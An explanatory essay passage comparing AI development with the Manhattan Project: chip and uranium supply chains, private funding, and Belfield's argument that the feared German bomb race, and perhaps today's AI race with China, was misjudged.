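By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord says they could not have kept control of supplies for long, because low-grade ore is so common. Advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium does. Belfield writes that each type of specialised equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

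A government can restrict chips more easily than uranium, which makes physical resources matter more for a country facing those restrictions. If that country tries to make its own chips, it mostly needs talent.

#### Private companies

Tooze stresses that AI developed in the private sector, funded first by technology companies' own cash and then by Wall Street, while the Manhattan Project was industrial policy run by the state. AI companies have now concentrated as much money on one project as the bomb cost, about $30 billion in today's money, which Martin and Halina thought only a rich state, probably at war, could do.

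The American bomb project lacked commitment until 1942, but AI companies already get it from revenue and investors, so they do not have to wait for a president to approve their plans. A government that wanted to take over AI development would have more trouble getting talent than chips, because it could direct chips to a national laboratory by law, but the researchers could resign. Martin and Halina doubt that any state could now gather the experts in one place, as the wartime government did.

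#### How much science remains

Martin and Halina also argue that most of the hard physics was complete before the Manhattan Project began, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. If so, AI needs talent more than the bomb did, and a crash programme is a riskier investment. Kwon and Jensen disagree because they think the essential mathematics is already known.

Companies have made a lot of progress since 2019 by enlarging models they do not fully understand, so money can evidently achieve much without settled principles. But the Manhattan Project had both money and the basic science, and it still needed new ideas to make implosion and the diffusion barrier work. The supply of chips and power will probably determine how soon AI reaches a goal that present methods can achieve, but if the goal requires another invention as important as the transformer, nobody can predict how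 long that will take.

### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Ord does not expect AI to repeat the history of the bomb. He notes that the world is not on the brink of total war, that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies may do much of the work. He advises readers to treat that history "not as a map" but as a traveller's account of a nearby country, which may warn them of dangers they had not considered.

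Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She replies to critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This defence holds for careful research, but much less well for a speech that uses the Manhattan Project only to suggest that a large enough budget will succeed.

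Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which began in private hands, spread gradually and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid may be a better guide to how AI will spread, but it is little help in understanding a contest to be first.

### Was the race with Germany real?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argued that the American bomb scientists had been wrong about their rival, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published a version of the argument. Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the American effort, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, and its arms factories needed the materials and workers that a crash programme would have used. The Manhattan Project therefore did not deter Hitler from building a bomb. It mainly brought nuclear weapons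 into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade in Belfield's view.

His second example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1961. In 1961 they estimated that it had four, while the United States had about forty.

Belfield fears that AI experts could make the same mistake about China. Before supporting a crash programme, he says, they should check the inputs to any rival effort: whether leading researchers have stopped publishing, where large amounts of compute are, and what the rival government is spending. He also thinks a crash programme would fail without leading AI scientists, which gives them influence over whether it happens. But that influence may not last. Martin and Halina note that a group of Manhattan Project physicists urged the government not to use the bomb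 militarily, and officials used it anyway.

The scientists' fear was reasonable when they started, and Belfield accepts that they were arguably right, given what they knew. Germany had begun work first, and Roosevelt backed a full effort months before the meeting in June 1942. Belfield's warning applies better to the end of the war. By late 1944 scientists at Los Alamos could learn that there was no German bomb to fear, but only Joseph Rotblat resigned over it.

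China's AI work is also easier to observe than Germany's uranium work was, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can test. At a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch said the race was real and called compute "the single most important input" to winning it. But good Chinese models do not prove that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations promoted the idea of a race, and that this idea led Washington to restrict chips.

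A mistake about China might also matter less than the mistake about Germany did. No company would have built Oak Ridge on its own, so without the fear of Hitler the American effort would probably have been much smaller. AI companies are competing for customers and would continue even if China stopped.

Belfield has since proposed an alternative to a national race, in which the United States and its allies would develop the most advanced AI together with private companies, starting with a pilot project and eventually making agreements with adversaries. Members would gain access to advanced chips. He assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on compute, and says the case for the plan would be much weaker if better methods greatly reduced the need for compute.
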